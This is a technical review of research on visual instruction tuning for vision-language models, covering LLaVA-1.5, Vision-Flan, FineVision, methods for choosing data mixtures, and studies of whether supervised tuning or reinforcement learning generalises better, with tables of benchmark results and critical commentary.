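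In FLAN's version of this experiment, dataset names alone gave about half the gain. The difference may come from InstructBLIP's language model, Flan-T5. Google had already instruction-tuned it on text, so it had less to gain from simply learning to attempt a task. The comparison has the same flaw as FLAN's, because the model trained without instructions still received them in most tests.

### Short answers and long ones

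*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the LLaVA team's follow-up paper, introduced LLaVA-1.5 and examined InstructBLIP's weakness. The team showed InstructBLIP the photograph of the man ironing on a taxi and asked, "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail." It answered "yes". Dai and colleagues had published a full paragraph from InstructBLIP about the same photograph, in reply to "What is unusual about this image?" The yes-or-no phrasing probably triggered the short answer.

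LLaVA had the opposite problem and wrote sentences when a test required one word. Dai and colleagues reasonably argue that long answers aren't always better. For example, when asked who painted the Mona Lisa, InstructBLIP just named Leonardo da Vinci, while LLaVA wrote three sentences.

Liu and colleagues blame InstructBLIP's short answers on its frozen language model and on some prompts that didn't make clear what kind of answer was wanted. A model that sees "Q: What color is the shirt? A:" paired with "Yellow" can learn to answer all questions about images in one word. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues had put words such as "briefly" into some templates, but not all. They had also frozen the language model, which left the small Q-Former to control answer length.

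### Stating the format in the prompt

For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues trained the language model as well and added a sentence to each short-answer question: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Their mixture has 665,000 examples:

| Data | Examples | Format stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from four labeled datasets | 244,000 | A single word or phrase |
| Multiple choice | 66,000 | The option's letter |
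| Captions for images that contain text | 22,000 | One sentence |
| Questions about image regions | 134,000 | A short description or box coordinates |
| LLaVA's generated examples | 158,000 | None |
| Text-only conversations with ChatGPT | 40,000 | None |

They made their changes one after another. In the next table, MME is a set of yes-or-no questions with a maximum score of 2,000, and MM-Vet has free-form answers that GPT-4 grades:

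| Change, in order | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | not reported | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Add VQAv2 questions | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| State the answer format | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| Two-layer connector | 47.3 | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| Add questions on knowledge and text in images | 50.0 | 1377.6 | 29.6 |
| Add questions about regions | 50.3 | 1426.5 | 30.8 |
| Raise resolution to 336 pixels | 51.4 | 1450 | 30.3 |
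| Add GQA's training questions | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |
| Add text-only conversations | 62.0 | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| 13-billion-parameter language model | 63.3 | 1531.3 | 36.1 |

Stating the format helped less in these tests than its reputation suggests. The VQAv2 questions account for three-quarters of the first 514 points gained on MME. The format sentence added the other 127, while MM-Vet dropped slightly. None of the three tests measures whether the model can still give long answers when a user wants them, which is the format sentence's main purpose. The evidence for that is mostly examples, such as LLaVA-1.5 answering a question about the ironing photograph with one sentence or a full paragraph, depending on the request.

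LLaVA-1.5 could also follow new format requests. VizWiz includes questions that can't be answered from the photograph, and the expected response to these is "Unanswerable". When the prompt included this instruction, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on these questions rose from 11.1 to 67.8 percent. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 53.6 on VizWiz and InstructBLIP 13B scored 33.4, but part of that gap must come from the prompt, because InstructBLIP's had no such instruction.

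The labeled questions probably also stopped LLaVA from always answering yes, because the correct answer to many of them is no. On POPE's hardest set, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 70.1 to 84.2.

LLaVA-1.5, however, largely abandoned the held-out design. Its GQA score rose by more than 10 points when GQA's training questions were added to the mixture, so the later GQA scores are little evidence of performance on new tasks. Training on a random half of the mixture preserved over 98 percent of the performance, which suggests many examples were redundant.

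### Vision-Flan: 187 labeled tasks

Xu's group at Virginia Tech returned to task variety with *Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a much larger collection of 187 tasks and 1.66 million examples, with at most 10,000 per task. The tasks range from reading X-rays to naming the maker of an aircraft. Seven graduate students prepared the data and wrote the instructions, and two senior researchers reviewed them. For each new task it invented, the team solved 20 examples by hand to check that the labels made sense.

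They then trained LLaVA-1.5's architecture on this data, starting before any visual instruction tuning. To separate variety from quantity, they held the total number of examples constant:

| Training data | MMBench | MME | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 10,000 examples each | 58.3 | 723.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| 187 tasks, about 500 each | 58.8 | 1314.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| 20 tasks, 10,000 examples each | 58.8 | 897.3 | 83.4 | 31.8 |
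| 187 tasks, about 1,000 each | 63.5 | 1373.5 | 83.6 | 33.7 |

This is a cleaner test of variety than FLAN's. More tasks helped in every column, but by far the most on MME. Scores on MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge, rose by at most 2 points. The result depends on the choice of the 10 or 20 tasks. Since no whole kinds of task were held out, some of the gain may come from covering more of what the benchmarks test.

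### A thousand examples for style

The model trained on all 187 tasks did well on benchmarks but wrote very short answers. Xu and colleagues therefore tuned it again on 1,000 of LLaVA's GPT-4-written examples. They also tried putting both kinds of data into a single training run. All the models below have 13 billion parameters:

| Model | MME | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1531.3 | 35.4 | 70.7 |
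| Vision-Flan only | 1537.8 | 33.4 | 38.5 |
| Vision-Flan, then 1,000 GPT-4 examples | 1490.6 | 38.0 | 78.3 |
| Vision-Flan mixed with 1,000 GPT-4 examples | 1364.0 | 36.6 | 52.7 |
| Vision-Flan mixed with 158,000 GPT-4 examples | 1317.9 | 36.8 | 63.9 |

Xu and colleagues doubled their model's LLaVA-Bench score by training it on a thousand generated examples in a second stage. Using more of them in that stage lowered the score again. The generated examples also made the model answer yes more often, even when asked about objects that weren't in the image. The same thousand examples helped far less when mixed with the 1.66 million labelled ones than when the model was trained on them last.

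Vision-Flan concludes that GPT-4's data adds little to the model's ability and mainly changes the form of its answers. That fits the scores, though LLaVA-Bench favours GPT-4's style. The score also rose by 4.6 points on MM-Vet, which checks answers for correctness. Fuller answers apparently included more of what the model had already recognised in the image.

### Which part of the model learns

Xu and colleagues then froze different parts of the model while training on Vision-Flan:

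| Trained parts | MMBench | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 936.3 | 51.9 |
| Connector | 52.4 | 1107.3 | 83.3 |
| Language model | 69.2 | 1495.5 | 85.6 |
| Both | 69.8 | 1537.8 | 85.9 |

In Vision-Flan's experiments, training only the language model worked almost as well as training both the language model and the connector. When the connector from the first stage was put back into the finished model, the model kept over 90 percent of its performance on most tests. Vision-Flan concludes that the connector learns its function from captions in the first stage, and that visual instruction tuning mainly teaches the language model to understand image features.

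The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The second is less certain, because the experiment shows where the learning happens but not what the language model learns. It could be getting better at interpreting the image vectors, or at the tasks and their answer formats. The POPE result is a reason for caution. Training the connector alone recovered 92 percent of the gain on that test, and it seems more likely that the model stopped always saying yes than that it saw far better.

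### Does conversation add only manner?

Xu and colleagues compare their result with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitating ChatGPT improved a model's style but not its accuracy. The result also resembles LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis. But the only generated data Xu and colleagues tested was LLaVA's, which a language model wrote without seeing the images, so the data could add little visual knowledge.

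Better generated data seems to add ability. In *MM-Instruct*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT invent instructions, such as writing an Instagram post about a picture, and condensed them into 293 types. A language model then answered the instructions using detailed captions from a strong vision-language model. Adding 234,000 of these examples to LLaVA-1.5's training data improved the 13-billion-parameter model on 9 of 12 benchmarks, although no questions in the new data were written to resemble the benchmarks. The VizWiz score rose from 53.6 to 56.3, but most gains were smaller. The captions probably transferred some of the stronger model's visual recognition ability to LLaVA-1.5.

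Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) increased task variety further in *TaskGalaxy*. They had GPT-4o expand a short list of tasks into 19,227 types and write 414,000 questions and answers while looking at the images. Three other models screened the results. Adding the data raised LLaVA-1.5's average score over 15 benchmarks by 4.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 3.8 at 13 billion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues credit task diversity, but the gain could also come from adding many more examples from a much stronger teacher.

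Text models don't show a clear division either. *ConsistentChat* (2025) reports tests of Qwen2.5 7B before and after tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations. The average score rose only from 60.6 to 62.3, but programming rose from 57.9 to 70.7, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 36.4 to 29.8. Some of this may be due to answer format, as it was with Gudibande and colleagues' factual questions.

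So what a model learns seems to depend more on whether the responses contain information or methods it lacks than on whether the data are labelled tasks or conversations. LLaVA's conversations contained little of either, and a thousand were enough to teach their style. *Visual Compositional Tuning* (2025) relies on this, using a random 5 percent of LLaVA-1.5's mixture to teach the response format and new, harder questions that combine several skills to teach visual reasoning. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), many recent systems also train on reasoning steps, tool calls and structured output, so a single example can teach both a skill and a format.

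### Following instructions about images, 2025 and 2026

Visual instruction tuning can weaken a language model's ability to follow instructions. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this using text classification tasks with odd labels. A prompt might tell the model to call a positive film review "foo", or even "negative". They put Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3.1 into LLaVA-1.5's architecture, and the Llama 2 Chat version performed markedly worse after tuning on LLaVA's original data.

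They then compared two sets of 5,000 examples about the same images, one with instructions about the output format and one without. Models trained with format instructions followed the labels better. This supports Liu and colleagues' remedy, but the scoring exaggerates the problem because it measures word overlap. For example, "The movie review is positive" scores only 0.4 when the expected answer is "positive". Part of the decline could therefore occur because LLaVA tends to answer in full sentences.

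A model can meet format constraints without looking at the picture, so He, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, wrote constraints that depend on it. A prompt might ask the model to describe only the pedestrians in a street scene. Their training set, VC-IFInstruct, has 10,000 examples with responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Their test, VC-IFEval, has 300 examples. Half of its score measures how many constraints the answer meets, and the other half measures whether a judge prefers the answer written with the image to one written without it.

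| Model | VC-IFEval | IFEval (text only) | MMBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 57.3 | 69.4 | 83.2 | 67.2 |
| Tuned on VC-IFInstruct | 63.0 | 69.6 | 82.1 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 50.1 | 51.8 | 72.5 | 43.3 |
| Tuned on VC-IFInstruct | 53.3 | 53.3 | 73.2 | 44.0 |

Training on ten thousand examples closed more than half the gap between the smaller Qwen model and its teacher, which scored 67.3. The same pipeline produced the training set and the test, so some of this gain may come from familiarity with the constraint types. He et al. say that their data also improves general visual reasoning. LLaVA-NeXT did improve on three of four general benchmarks, but Qwen got slightly worse on three of the four. Preference tuning on the same prompts worked better, raising Qwen to 66.1 on VC-IFEval with smaller losses on MMBench and a gain on MM-Vet.

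## FineVision: filtering and mixing visual instruction data at scale

By 2025, researchers had published hundreds of image datasets like those behind LLaVA-1.5 and Vision-Flan, in different formats and sometimes using the same pictures. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) merged more than 200 of them into an open collection of 24.3 million examples, about 15 times as many as Vision-Flan. They then tested whether a model learns more from the larger collection, and whether removing its weaker examples helps.

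### One format for 200 datasets

FineVision turns every source into a conversation, usually about an image, using templates much as FLAN did. A caption becomes the answer to a randomly chosen request such as "Describe this image". A label such as "cat left of dog" becomes a yes-or-no question. For each dataset, Anthropic's Claude analysed the labels, planned the conversion and wrote the script. A person then checked the plan, the script and a sample of the output.

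The collection also has examples of a model operating a computer or phone from screenshots. The original datasets used different names for the same action, so the team mapped these names to one set of commands, such as click(x, y), with positions given as fractions of the screen.

FineVision has 17.3 million images and 9.5 billion answer tokens, spread very unevenly across 185 subsets. One subset of questions about objects holds 23 percent of the answer tokens, so it probably has far more influence on training than most of the others.

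### Duplicates and test images

Wiedmann and colleagues searched for duplicate images using a network trained to recognise altered copies, which turns each image into a vector. They counted two images as a match if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They inspected overlapping subsets by hand and merged some, including three versions of a set of science diagrams.

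The FineVision team also compared the collection's images with those in 66 public benchmarks. About 1.0 percent matched a test image, versus 2.2 to 3.1 percent in three earlier open collections. The method can wrongly match two charts drawn from the same template with different numbers, and it can miss a copied hand drawing. Because a match doesn't prove a leak, the team removed the matches only in an experiment and left them in the published data. Anyone who trains on the published data may therefore be training on some test images.

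For the main comparison, they trained a 460-million-parameter model on each collection for 20,000 steps and averaged its accuracy on 11 benchmarks:

| Training data | Examples | Accuracy | Accuracy without matching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 3.9 million | 35.9 | 33.2 |
| The Cauldron | 1.8 million | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Cambrian-7M | 7.1 million | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| FineVision | 24.3 million | 49.6 | 48.0 |

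Removing images that matched test images widened FineVision's lead over Cambrian-7M from 5 points to 7, so leaked test images don't explain the lead. But training for 20,000 steps means only a little more than one pass through FineVision and many passes through the smaller collections. The experiment shows that new examples help more than repeated ones for the same amount of training, but it doesn't show that FineVision's examples are better.

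Size isn't the only factor, since LLaVA-OneVision has twice as many examples as The Cauldron and scored lower. Wiedmann and colleagues also measured how evenly each collection covers different kinds of image. They took the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the image vectors along independent directions and calculated

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio is 2 when two directions have equal variance and 1.22 when one of them has 90 percent of the variance. The four collections, in the order of the table, have ratios of 87, 129, 153 and 183, and their accuracy rises in the same order. Four collections are too few to establish a relationship, but this fits the earlier evidence that variety helps.

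### Ratings that made poor filters

Two Qwen models then rated every question and answer from 1 to 5 on four properties:

- how well formatted the text is
- how relevant the answer is to the question
- how much the question depends on seeing an image
- how well the image supports the question

Wiedmann and colleagues trained models only on examples that scored above a threshold. They tried various thresholds for each of the four ratings separately and for all four together. Filtering generally didn't help, and in the test that combined the ratings, the unfiltered data gave the best result.

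The ratings may explain this. On formatting, 97 percent of the turns scored 4 or 5, so filtering on it removes little. The two visual ratings vary mostly by task. Questions about charts scored low on needing the image, and captioning scored low on how well the image supports the question, even though the question asks for a description of that image. Filtering on these ratings therefore removes much of a useful category along with any bad examples.

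This result is good evidence against filtering by automatic ratings, and Wiedmann and colleagues claim no more than that. It seems to contradict LIMA's claim that a small, excellent dataset is enough, but the two experiments were very different. LIMA started from a 65-billion-parameter model that had already learned a great deal, and people judged how helpful its answers were. FineVision's model was less than a hundredth of that size, learned its visual skills in a single stage of training, and was tested on how many answers it got right. Choosing 1,000 examples by hand, as LIMA did, is also very different from dropping those with low automatic ratings.

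### Molmo: people describing images aloud

Proprietary models wrote many of FineVision's answers, including those that GPT-4 and GPT-4V wrote for LLaVA and LVIS-Instruct4V. The Allen Institute for AI, which led Tülu 3, avoided using proprietary models' answers for its Molmo models. It had people describe images aloud, so that they couldn't easily paste in a chatbot's answer (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, *Molmo and PixMo*, 2024).

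The PixMo data has detailed captions for pretraining, free-form questions and answers for fine-tuning, and examples that teach Molmo to point at things in an image. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the data was collected without using outside proprietary vision-language models. The survey describes the 72-billion-parameter Molmo as matching GPT-4o and other proprietary models of 2024, based on 11 benchmarks and about 325,000 human comparisons.

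So a strong model of that time could be built without a proprietary teacher for images. The largest Molmo still relied on outside data, because it started from Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data isn't public. Its successor, Molmo2 (2026), extends the open weights and data to video and to locating objects. In *DecoupleMix*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) count Molmo2 among the open models that have made substantial progress, but still see a considerable gap between open and proprietary models.

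### Calculating a mixture

Training on a pool such as FineVision still requires deciding how much of each kind of data to use. Developers have usually set the shares by hand, as the Tülu 3 team did for text. In *MaD-Mix*, Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2026) calculated them instead. They worked with the public LLaVA-OneVision data, which has four image domains (general questions, documents and charts, mathematics, and reading text) and one text-only domain.

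1. **Represent each domain.** They take a model that has finished its earlier training but not instruction tuning, and run 512 examples from each dataset through it. They average the model's internal vectors within each domain, separately for text and images.
2. **Compare the domains.** They calculate the inner product of every pair of average vectors, which is larger when the vectors point the same way. Adding the results for text and images gives a matrix K.
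3. **Score them.** The scores are s = K(K + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix, λ is a constant that damps minor patterns, and δ holds the number of input types in each domain: two for images with text, one for text alone.
4. **Convert scores to shares.** Domain i gets a share of exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

A domain scores highly when it points in the direction that the domains have in common. Here is an invented case with λ = 1 and vectors of length 1. The two image domains have an inner product of 0.5 for text and 0.5 for images, and each has an inner product of 0.2 with the text-only domain:

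| Domain | Input types | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2 | 1.52 | 41.7% |
| Documents | 2 | 1.52 | 41.7% |
| Text only | 1 | 0.60 | 16.6% |

The text-only domain gets less partly because it differs from the others and partly because it has only one type of input. On the real data, the method gave these shares, shown next to those that LLaVA-OneVision's developers had chosen:

| Domain | Equal shares | Developers' choice | MaD-Mix |
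|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20.0% | 36.1% | 22.1% |
| Documents, charts and screens | 20.0% | 20.6% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20.0% | 20.1% | 16.6% |
| Reading text | 20.0% | 8.9% | 15.7% |
| Text only | 20.0% | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| **Average score, 0.5B model** | 38.00 | 38.67 | 39.24 |
| **Average score, 7B model** | 56.98 | 57.42 | 57.71 |

The gain over equal shares is 1.2 points for the small model and 0.7 for the large one. Half of the small model's gain comes from one of the ten benchmarks, MMBench, where the large model gained almost nothing. The published error margins cover repeated testing but not repeated training, so the differences may be less certain than they look. Calculating the shares takes under an hour on one processor, while training the large model takes 620 processor-hours, so the calculation would save work even if it only matched hand-tuned shares.

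Xie and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, which favors domains unlike the others. It scored 37.62, lower than giving every domain an equal share. Variety helped in many of the earlier experiments, but giving the most weight to the most unusual data is evidently not a good way to achieve variety.

### Searching with trial runs

DecoupleMix, from ByteDance, finds its shares by training. It applies to continued pretraining on images and text, before instruction tuning, but the problem is the same. The team varies one category's share at a time and keeps the value that scores best. Within each category, a model judge rates every dataset for quality and difficulty, and the datasets' shares wᵢ maximise

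Σ wᵢ · (rating of dataset i) − γ Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

The last term rewards spreading training over many datasets. If no dataset runs out of examples, the best shares are proportional to exp(rating / γ). With two datasets rated 4 and 3, the higher-rated one gets 73 percent of the training when γ = 1 and 62 percent when γ = 2.

Pooling all the datasets in proportion to size gave a 4-billion-parameter model an average score of 56.6. Using the new shares between categories raised the average to 57.1, and also using the new shares within categories raised it to 58.2. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing among similar datasets, which MaD-Mix leaves in proportion to their size. The judge's ratings agreed well with experts' ratings, but on only ten examples.

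In *CLIVO*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) search for a separate data mixture for each target ability. They sort 8 million instructions into 100 clusters by meaning and train 128 trial models on different mixtures. For each ability, they then find 64 examples whose loss best predicts the trial models' benchmark scores. They adjust each cluster's share of the mixture to lower the loss on those examples. To avoid training a new model at every step, they average the parameters of 100 models, each tuned on one cluster, weighted by the clusters' shares.

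The chosen mixtures are lopsided. For general visual questions, 73 percent of the examples come from one cluster of short questions about images. For knowledge, measured with MMLU and a harder version of it, 59 percent come from a cluster of text-only science and mathematics. Some of this imbalance probably reflects the benchmarks' answer formats as well as the skills they test.

With 100,000 examples, CLIVO keeps 97.2 percent of the score from training on all 8 million. That figure averages four targets, each with its own mixture and its own model. A developer who wants a single general model should look at the mixture for the overall target:

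| Training data | Average over seven benchmarks | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 million examples | 71.0 | 100% |
| 100,000 chosen by CLIVO | 68.1 | 95.9% |
| 100,000 chosen at random | 66.6 | 93.8% |

An eightieth of the data is nearly enough here, and choosing it carefully adds 1.5 points. This is closer to LIMA's result than to FineVision's, probably because the 7-billion-parameter model had already gone through two stages of multimodal training.

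### Keeping 15 percent

CLIVO's trial models require a lot of compute, and a selection made with one model may not suit another. In *OnceSelect*, Dong, Pu and colleagues (2026) train a small selector once and reuse it. They use CLIP to turn each image and instruction into vectors, group the examples into clusters, and train a classifier on the most typical 3 percent to predict an example's cluster. They stop training early so that the classifier still has low confidence on unusual examples, then favor the examples with the lowest confidence. A final step avoids picking near-duplicates. The method does not use the examples' responses at any stage.

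A model trained on a selected 15 percent of LLaVA-1.5's data kept 99.2 percent of its full-data performance across nine scores. Training on a random 15 percent kept 95.7 percent. Selecting by length kept only 84.4 percent, which shows that a plausible selection rule can do much worse than random selection, as it can with text data.

The same selector also worked on a version of Vision-Flan that it hadn't been trained on, where its subset gave 103.4 percent of the full dataset's performance. With newer models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families, the 15 percent subset of LLaVA-1.5's data gave between 99.9 and 106.7 percent. Scores above 100 mean that models did better when trained on the subset than on the full dataset. As with the old text datasets, this may be because the subset does less damage, so a comparison with a random subset of the same size would make these figures more informative.

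The benefit of careful selection also depends on how much data is kept. *CoIDO* (2025), another selection method, does not test subsets larger than half the data because random choice may do well there. That fits LLaVA-1.5's result with a random half of its mixture. But random selection can evidently lower scores even when most of the data remains. Lee and Hwang, who select examples by how much the image helps predict the answer, tried a random 70 percent for comparison, and most scores fell.

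### Losing text skills

Training on images can make a language model worse at text, and keeping some text in the mixture is the obvious remedy. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), which presents a family of medical vision-language models, tests the effect of this text by training the 7-billion-parameter version on the full mixture and again without the text-only data. Removing the text improved several image scores but made the model worse at text-only tasks. When the total amount of training is limited, including text can therefore lower some image scores, so a developer who looks only at image benchmarks will tend to use too little text.

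All ten benchmarks in the MaD-Mix experiments include images, so the experiments can't show whether cutting the text-only share from 20 to 14 percent did any harm.

The kind of text also matters. In another run, the Aloe-Vision team kept only medical data, including both image and text-only examples. Medical text with step-by-step reasoning rose from 29.7 to 41.5 percent of the tokens in the loss, and the model did consistently worse. The team suspects the model had learned to write long answers even when the prompt asked for only the letter of an option. If so, text data can bring back the answer-length problem that LLaVA-1.5's format instructions were meant to solve.

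Developers differ widely on how much text-only data to include. It made up about 6 percent of the training mix for LLaVA-1.5 and 14 percent for LLaVA-OneVision. In FineVision, text-only examples make up about 35 percent of the total but only 20 percent of the answer tokens. Half of these examples come from OpenOrca, so a vision-language model trained in 2025 could still learn from prompts that Google researchers wrote for FLAN in 2021.

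### From images to video

Researchers usually extend the recipe to video by treating a clip as a series of images and adding questions about it to the mixture. The main difficulty is sequence length. At 256 vectors per image, eight frames would fill all 2,048 tokens that the original LLaVA's language model could process, leaving no room for a question. The MaD-Mix experiments used sequences of 8,192 tokens. The ByteDance team tested its models on eight frames per video, which is enough to recognise a scene but can easily miss a brief event.

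Xie and colleagues added video questions as a sixth domain and recalculated the shares. Video got 20.5 percent, and text-only data fell to 5.9. These are the scores on two video benchmarks and the average over all 12:

| Model and mixture | MVBench | Video-MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, equal shares | 36.7 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| 0.5B, MaD-Mix | 40.7 | 13.8 | 35.8 |
| 7B, equal shares | 52.7 | 29.8 | 52.9 |
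| 7B, MaD-Mix | 53.6 | 30.3 | 54.4 |

Most of the large model's improvement was on image tests. MVBench covers general video understanding, while Video-MMMU tests what a model can learn from educational videos. A better mixture barely changed the Video-MMMU score. The small text-only share is a bigger concern here than in the image experiment, since again none of the benchmarks measures text skills alone.

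### What pretraining now does

Recent open models have moved much of the question-and-answer data that LLaVA kept for its second stage into pretraining. Xie and colleagues at ByteDance first train only the connector, on 8 billion tokens of captions. They then train the whole model on up to 80 billion tokens. This data includes general questions, reading text, science problems and operating software, and much of it would have counted as instruction data in 2023.

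Before any instruction tuning with images, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.5 on 16 benchmarks, the same as Alibaba's finished Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. This doesn't show that instruction tuning is unnecessary, because the language model inside was already instruction-tuned on text, and the team used multiple-choice questions where it could to make the scores depend less on following instructions. Those tests provide little evidence of whether the model would write a caption in a requested style or respond that a photograph is too blurred to read.

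## GeneralPoints: does supervised tuning generalise or memorise?

Most of the experiments so far varied the training examples and kept the training method the same. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, on the same tasks. Supervised tuning made the model much worse at following a prompt rule that differed from the one used in training, and reinforcement learning made it somewhat better. Several groups have since tested how far this result holds.

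### Cards and street directions

In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model gets four cards and must use each card's value exactly once to make 24. In V-IRL, a navigation task based on real streets, the model follows written directions and chooses one move at a time. Both tasks have a text version and an image version. In the image version, the model must first recognise the cards or landmarks.

Each task also has two possible rules, and the prompt states which one applies. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. For navigation, the model learned to turn by compass direction ("north") and then had to use relative directions ("slightly left"). Take an ace, a 3, a king and a 6:

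| Rule | Value of the king | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | (10 × 3 − 6) × 1 = 24 |
| Changed | 13 | (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24 |

A model that has only learned that a king is worth 10 will give the first solution under both rules. That solution is wrong under the changed rule, where none of the four cards is worth 10.

Chu and colleagues first gave the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision some supervised tuning. They then trained one copy with more supervised tuning on expert answers and another with reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. In the card game, the model scored 5 points for a correct equation and lost 1 to 3 for an error. After a wrong answer, it received an error message and could try again, up to five attempts in all.

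### Results under the changed rule

These are the percentages of card games solved and of single navigation moves chosen correctly:

| Task | Shared starting point | More supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, image | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The model probably kept giving compass directions, since its accuracy fell from 80.8 to 1.3 percent. Reinforcement learning avoided this drop, but the model still failed 85 percent of the card games. With the same total computation, training with up to ten attempts raised accuracy under the changed rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for a single attempt.

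The paper's example prompt for the changed card rule contradicts itself. It first sets the face cards to 11, 12 and 13, but the output format counts them as 10. This may be only a mistake in the figure, but if the experiments used the same wording, it could explain some of the low card scores, though not the navigation results.

### New colors and new cities

To test changes in appearance, Chu and colleagues kept the rules the same. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities:

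| Task | Shared starting point | More supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Routes in nine cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The navigation scores correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes out of 18, so the gain from reinforcement learning is large, but the loss from supervised tuning is only one route.

Supervised tuning also had trouble with the image version of the card game under the training conditions. Chu and colleagues tried ten more combinations of settings, and none showed steady improvement beyond a 30 percent success rate. Because the model never learned the game properly, these results are weak evidence about whether learning transfers.

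Reinforcement learning improved the model's recognition of the cards, while supervised tuning made it worse. Chu and colleagues attribute the improvement to rewarding the outcome. But they also deducted 1.5 points for misreading a card, which trained recognition directly.

### Why supervised tuning still came first

When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the scoring program couldn't extract an equation, so there was almost nothing to reward. A short period of supervised tuning fixed the format. Whether this step is needed depends on the base model, since DeepSeek had successfully trained another with reinforcement learning alone.

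After far too much supervised tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's accuracy under the changed rule, and the model kept using the old one.

### One rule per task

The tuned model followed the new rule less well than it had before tuning, even though the rule was in the prompt. This result challenges the belief, encouraged by FLAN and its successors, that training on instructions and good responses gives a model a general skill at following instructions.

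But the supervised data stated only one rule for each task. A model can learn to predict every response in such data without using the rule. The string-rewriting models had to train on hundreds of rules before they could apply new ones. The experiment is closer to fine-tuning on a single task than to FLAN's instruction tuning. A company that trains a model to sort complaints with one fixed prompt could see the same failure when it renames a department.

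Chu and colleagues tried more varied supervised data by adding failed attempts and error messages to the prompts, but accuracy under the changed rule still fell. They concluded that the cause was supervised tuning itself rather than the data. That doesn't follow, because the added examples all used the same rule. Still, training on a single rule can't be the whole explanation, since the model improved with reinforcement learning, which also used only one rule.

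### Varied rules and written-out reasoning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the text card game with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It also added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where the rule change renames the moves, for example using "1" for up.

They first checked what the failing models were doing by stating a new rule in the prompt but scoring the answers by the old one. Llama scored 68 percent on the card game, close to its 71 percent under the training rule, and Llama and Qwen both scored at least 90 percent on Sokoban. In these cases the models could still play well, but they followed the old rule. Qwen scored only 1 percent on the card game, so its failures there must have had another cause.

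The researchers then changed the supervised data in two ways. They varied the rule, for example by having the face cards count as 8 in some prompts and 9 in others. Separately, they replaced bare answers with responses that included written-out reasoning. Llama's percentages of solved card games were:

| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
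|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning, one rule | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. In the card game, this is true when the face cards count as 5. On the original test, where they count as 11, 12 and 13, varied rules raised accuracy only from 0 to 6 percent, and nearly all the improvement came from reasoning. Numbers above 10 had never appeared in training, so the model had to calculate with unfamiliar numbers as well as read the rule.

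In Sokoban, varying the names of the moves was enough to raise Qwen's accuracy with new names from zero to between 84 and 92 percent, without any reasoning in the responses.

The success of the reasoning data cannot be credited entirely to supervised tuning, because the data came from a Qwen3 8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They kept only its correct answers. They also reported the version of each model with the best average score across the tests, including those with changed rules. This favors any method whose accuracy peaks and then falls.

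They also tried penalising changes to the model's parameters. With the strongest penalty, Llama's accuracy with renamed Sokoban moves rose from 0 to between 48 and 67 percent, while its accuracy under the training rule fell from 92 to 77 percent. Earlier studies found that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point, which may be one reason it does less damage.

### Stopping too late or too early

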